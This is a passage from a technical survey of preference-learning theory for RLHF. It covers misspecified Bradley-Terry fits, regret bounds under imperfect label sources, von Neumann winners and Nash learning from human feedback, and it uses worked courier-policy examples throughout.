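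Most evidence on how stable people's preferences are over months comes from political surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. No study appears to have asked people to compare the same texts or robot runs again after several months. The bounds in section 8 therefore depend on amounts of drift that nobody seems to have measured for this kind of feedback.

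Even on a single day, a person's stated preference can depend on how the question is asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people could choose one gamble over another but bid more for the one they rejected. They suggest that bidders start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, while a choice has no such starting point. A developer who combines ratings with comparisons may therefore be combining two different rankings from the same person. A theorem about comparisons bounds the error only relative to the ranking behind the comparisons, and doesn't establish that this ranking is a better guide to what the person wants than the one behind the ratings.

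## Guarantees that survive a wrong choice model

If no stable score explains a person's labels, a developer can treat the labels as those of one ideal judge with errors and assume a bound on the total error, or drop the score and look for a policy that is preferred in a majority of comparisons. Both approaches have theoretical guarantees, but these are weaker than a regret bound under the Bradley-Terry model.

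### What maximum likelihood learns from a false model

Suppose A beats B with probability p, and the fitted model predicts q. The average loss per label is then a term that depends only on p, plus the KL divergence between p and q. With unlimited labels, maximum likelihood therefore finds the scores whose predictions have the smallest average divergence from the truth, over the pairs that the developer shows. Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition for every option A:

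sum over options B of share(A, B) · [ P(A beats B) − σ(s(A) − s(B)) ] = 0

where share(A, B) is the fraction of comparisons between A and B. The model predicts the right number of wins for each option but can be wrong about every pair. When all shares are equal, this gives the Borda ranking from section 7. Under linear utility, the model instead reproduces the average feature difference between preferred and rejected runs.

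For example, suppose a courier customer's choices form a cycle. Fast beats balanced 80% of the time, balanced beats careful 70% of the time, and careful beats fast 60% of the time. If the developer shows all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward puts fast 0.41 points above the other two. If one pair never appears, the Bradley-Terry model fits the other two exactly:

| Pair never shown | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
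|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and balanced | Balanced, careful, fast | Balanced wins 78% | 20% |
| Balanced and careful | Careful, fast, balanced | Careful wins 86% | 30% |
| Careful and fast | Fast, balanced, careful | Fast wins 90% | 40% |

Any of the three policies can come out on top, and held-out labels on the pairs shown would reveal no error.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted reward therefore depends on the policy that generated the data. This matters when developers repeatedly collect labels, fit a reward and retrain. Suppose the courier runs its current favourite 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and the customer compares random pairs of these runs. When fast is the favourite, the new reward ranks careful first. When careful is the favourite, it ranks balanced first, and when balanced is the favourite,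 it ranks fast first again, so the process never settles, however many labels each stage uses.

### Limiting the total error

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, keep a single ideal judge, whose labels follow a hidden score and a known link function. In each episode the agent runs its chosen policy and a fixed reference policy, and M sources each label the same pair of trajectories. A source might be a person, an expert or another model. Its probability of preferring the agent's run may differ from the ideal judge's, but over T episodes these differences must add up to at most ω:

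sum over episodes of | source's probability − ideal judge's probability | ≤ ω

Regret is also measured in probabilities. Each episode adds the gap between the best policy's chance of beating the reference, according to the ideal judge, and the chosen policy's chance. The best policy by this measure may not have the highest average score, because win probabilities and average scores can rank policies differently (section 1).

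When the agent knows the transition probabilities and the score is linear in d features, regret is at most about

d · √(T/M) + d · ω

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term reflects noise, which shrinks when the agent averages M independent labels. The second reflects systematic error, which averaging does not remove if the sources share it.

Suppose each of four sources is off by 2 percentage points in every episode. The table omits the factor d, which multiplies both terms.

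| Episodes T | Noise term √(T/4) | Error term ω | Sum per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 20,000 | 0.0205 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.02005 |

The sum per episode approaches 0.02 instead of zero, and the error term exceeds the noise term after 625 episodes. At 10,000 episodes, going from 4 sources to 100 would reduce the noise term from 50 to 10, but the sum only from 250 to 210.

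No algorithm can avoid this in general. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one policy to the reference 52% of the time and another 50% of the time, but every source prefers each of them 50% of the time. The sources deviate from the ideal judge by 2 percentage points only when the agent runs the better policy, so ω = 200 is enough for 10,000 episodes. The labels contain no information about which policy is better, so if each is equally likely to be the better one, any agent runs the worse one in half the episodes on average and has an expected regret of 100. Shi and colleagues use a second construction for the noise term and obtain a lower bound of order max(√(T/M), ω).

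By definition, ω must limit a source's total deviation whatever policies the agent runs. If a source has one fixed, mistaken reward, the agent could keep running the policy that the source misjudges most, so ω must grow in proportion to T. It can grow more slowly only if the source's errors fade or affect a limited number of episodes. For example, if a source's deviation in episode t is 0.5/√t, the total after 10,000 episodes is about 100. If a person has a lasting bias, the theorem can't promise that the average regret will vanish.

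### Why pooling the labels can be worse

A developer might average the M labels, fit a model by least squares and explore optimistically, allowing only for random noise. Shi and colleagues argue that an agent built this way can have regret of order ω√T, capped at order T. With ω = 10, 10,000 episodes and four sources, ω√T is 1,000, while √(T/M) + ω is 60. They translate the problem into a linear bandit with corrupted rewards, but cite earlier work for the ω√T loss instead of proving it in full.

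Wrong labels are dangerous on unfamiliar pairs, where the agent has little data and a few such labels can move the fit so far that the set of plausible models no longer contains the true one. The agent may then keep choosing policies that look good only because of the error. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to labels on pairs where the plausible models still disagree strongly. This limits how far any label can move the fit, without requiring the agent to know which labels are wrong.

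The agent needs an upper limit on ω before it starts. If the true value exceeds that limit, the only remaining guarantee is that regret is at most T. Shi and colleagues suggest a default limit of √(T/M), which is 50 in the example. That allows an average deviation of half a percentage point, so the 2-point bias would exceed it. With 100 sources, the default allows only a tenth of a point.

Labels alone can't confirm that ω is small, because all the sources may share a bias, but disagreement between sources can show that it is large. One group of raters in section 7 chooses fast over balanced 90% of the time, and the other does so 1.5% of the time. The ideal judge's probability must differ from at least one group's by 44 percentage points or more. If the reference policy is balanced, ω must therefore be at least 4,400 for 10,000 episodes. Treating one group's goal as an error doesn't give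 a useful bound here, and it hides a choice about whose goal counts.

Adding sources also doesn't help the agent learn the environment, because they all label the same run. If the transitions are unknown and linear in p features, the bound gains a term of about H·√(p³T), regardless of the number of sources. With H = 20 steps and p = 10 features, this term alone exceeds T until about 400,000 episodes.

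### Replacing the best policy with a von Neumann winner

If no score explains the labels, "the best policy" may have no meaning. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly randomized, that beats every other policy at least half the time. In the cycle above, no single policy qualifies, but a random mixture does:

| Policy | Share in the mixture | Mixture's chance of beating it |
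|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1/3 | 50% |
| Balanced | 1/6 | 50% |
| Careful | 1/2 | 50% |

The mixture beats fast with probability 1/3 × 50% + 1/6 × 20% + 1/2 × 60% = 50%. In a three-way cycle, each policy's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so careful gets the largest share because fast beats balanced by the widest margin. An agent that maximised the reward fitted to data in which every pair is compared equally often would always run fast, which loses to careful 60% of the time.

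A von Neumann winner always exists, by the minimax theorem for two-player games. In the game used here, each player chooses a policy, and the player whose run the person prefers wins. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee more than a 50% chance of winning, and a policy that guarantees 50% is a von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner (section 8), it is the only von Neumann winner.

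Wang and colleagues use this game to find a von Neumann winner. They create two independent copies of the environment, and one player acts in each. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to another policy, and in this game both policies in an equilibrium are von Neumann winners.

How the agent finds the equilibrium depends on what the person judges. If the person judges only the final states, such as how clean a kitchen is after a robot has worked in it, each player can run a standard algorithm for rewards that an adversary may change. After each round, the player whose run the person prefers receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. If both players have low regret, meaning that no fixed policy would have given either of them much more reward, their average play is close to an equilibrium.

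The theorem measures error by the duality gap. A gap of ε means that no policy beats the one found with a probability above 1/2 + ε/2. With S states and A actions, about

S² · A · H³ / ε²

rounds are enough, each with one comparison. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 32 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms, to ensure that no policy wins more than 55% of the time. When transitions and rewards are linear in d features, the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, or about 10³² for 10 features. The algorithms are efficient in the sense that their running time is polynomial, but these bounds are no help in planning an experiment.

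For judgments of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible preference functions and transition probabilities. The number of comparisons needed to learn the preferences grows as D·log(F)/ε², where F is the number of candidate functions and D is their eluder dimension. This bound has no separate factor of kappa because the agent estimates probabilities directly, without converting them into scores.

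The agent still can't learn arbitrary preferences. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are up to 10⁵² trajectories, too many to learn a separate probability for each pair. The developer therefore has to supply a manageable set of functions that contains the true one. The set can include functions that represent cyclic preferences, but it can still leave out the true function, just as a linear score can fail to fit the true preferences. Preferences must also stay fixed over time.

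### Nash learning for language models

Munos and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They train a preference model to predict which of two responses to a prompt a randomly chosen person would prefer. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appeared in the data, unlike a Bradley-Terry reward. This doesn't hold for pairs that never appeared.

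They then look for the equilibrium of a game in which each player pays a KL penalty, with strength τ, for moving away from a reference policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. It forms an opponent by moving the current policy slightly towards the reference policy.
2. It multiplies the opponent's probability for each response by e^(η·v), where v is the response's chance of beating the opponent and η is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

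After T updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates for τ = 0.1, and after about 8 million for τ = 0.01. The guarantee applies to the current policy, whereas many game-solving methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which developers would have to store. But the theorem assumes that the win probabilities are known exactly, so it doesn't bound the number of human labels needed to estimate them.

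In a text summarisation test judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, the best version of the method beat a model trained on a fitted reward in 60% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that they did not design the test to show that either approach is better.

### Counting labels when preferences can cycle

To bound the learning cost, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume a specific form for the preferences. If φ(A) is the vector of d known features of response A, then

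P(A beats B) = σ( φ(A)ᵀ Θ φ(B) )

where Θ is an unknown matrix whose entries change sign when its rows and columns are swapped. Swapping the responses therefore reverses the odds. With a constant added to the features, ordinary linear utility is a special case. But the model also allows cycles. With two features, Θ contains just one unknown number. If that number is 0.98 and the feature vectors of three responses have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next 70% of the time.

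In each round, one response comes from the equilibrium policy for the current estimate of Θ, and the other from an exploration policy. Regret measures the equilibrium policy's shortfall against its strongest opponent, including the penalties for moving away from the reference policy. It excludes the exploration policy's losses, as the logarithmic bound in section 2 excluded the reference policy's.

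The bound depends on a feature-diversity assumption, which requires the exploration policy to produce responses whose features vary in every direction. Formally, the average of φφᵀ must have no eigenvalue below some positive number C, which is at most 1/d for d features. Suppose the courier's features are speed and safety, divided by 10.2 so that no vector is longer than 1. Choosing the fast run and the careful run equally often gives C = 0.31, out of a possible 0.5. If every available run had equal speed and safety, C would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply.

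With a logistic link, regret is at most the smaller of

η · κ · d⁴ · (log T)² / C and d² · √(κT/C) · log T

up to constants, where a small η means a heavy penalty. The first bound works because, with a penalty, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the error in Θ. Wu and colleagues' bound for general preferences in section 2 grows exponentially with η. Lee and colleagues avoid this by assuming feature diversity, and their result also covers many penalties other than KL.

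Without a penalty, a policy can lose at most 0.5 per round. With 10 features, C = 0.1, η = 1, the smallest possible kappa of 4, and an assumed value of 1 for the unstated constant, the first bound still takes about 305 million rounds to fall below 0.5 per round. The result also covers only single-step problems and assumes that the agent can compute the equilibrium for any estimate of Θ.

### What winning majorities leaves out

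Adding a poor policy can change which policy a pooled reward ranks first, and a von Neumann winner avoids this failure. For the two groups in section 7, the fitted reward ranked the fast policy first among three policies, but ranked the balanced policy first when the developer added the poor one. The fast policy beats each of the others in a majority of the pooled labels, so it is the von Neumann winner with or without the poor policy. The winner also doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, provided every pair has enough labels.

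However, fast has a lower average score than balanced. Like the fitted reward, a von Neumann winner may not reflect how much a minority loses, because the labels understate strong preferences. It also need not be close to the best policy for any particular person. Someone in the smaller group gets 2.8 points from fast but could get 9.2 from careful.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a single reward does. In their example, each of three types of people has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward always chooses the first response. If the first type's share rises to 35%, that policy always chooses the second. The equilibrium probabilities of the three responses barely change, from 34%, 34%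 and 32% to 32.5%, 32.5% and 35%.

This stability depends on the cycle. With only two responses and no KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the response that the majority prefers, as a policy maximizing a fitted reward would. A drop in support from 50.1% to 49.9% therefore switches it entirely from one response to the other. A KL penalty smooths this change, but it would do the same for a reward-based policy.

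When the winner does randomize, its guarantee applies only before a policy is drawn. The courier customer with cyclic preferences gets the fast policy on a third of trips, but would choose the careful one over it 60% of the time. The same problem arises whichever policy is drawn, because each policy in the cycle loses to another.

The mismatch between wins and average scores also means that a policy with a duality gap of zero can have a large Pareto gap, even if one score explains every label. Suppose a steady policy always earns 5 on both speed and safety, while a risky policy earns 0 on both with probability 0.6 and 100 on both otherwise. If a person weights the objectives equally and chooses with logistic noise, the steady policy wins 60% of comparisons, so it is the von Neumann winner of the two and has a duality gap of zero. But the risky policy averages 40 on each objective, so the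 steady policy has a Pareto gap of 35.
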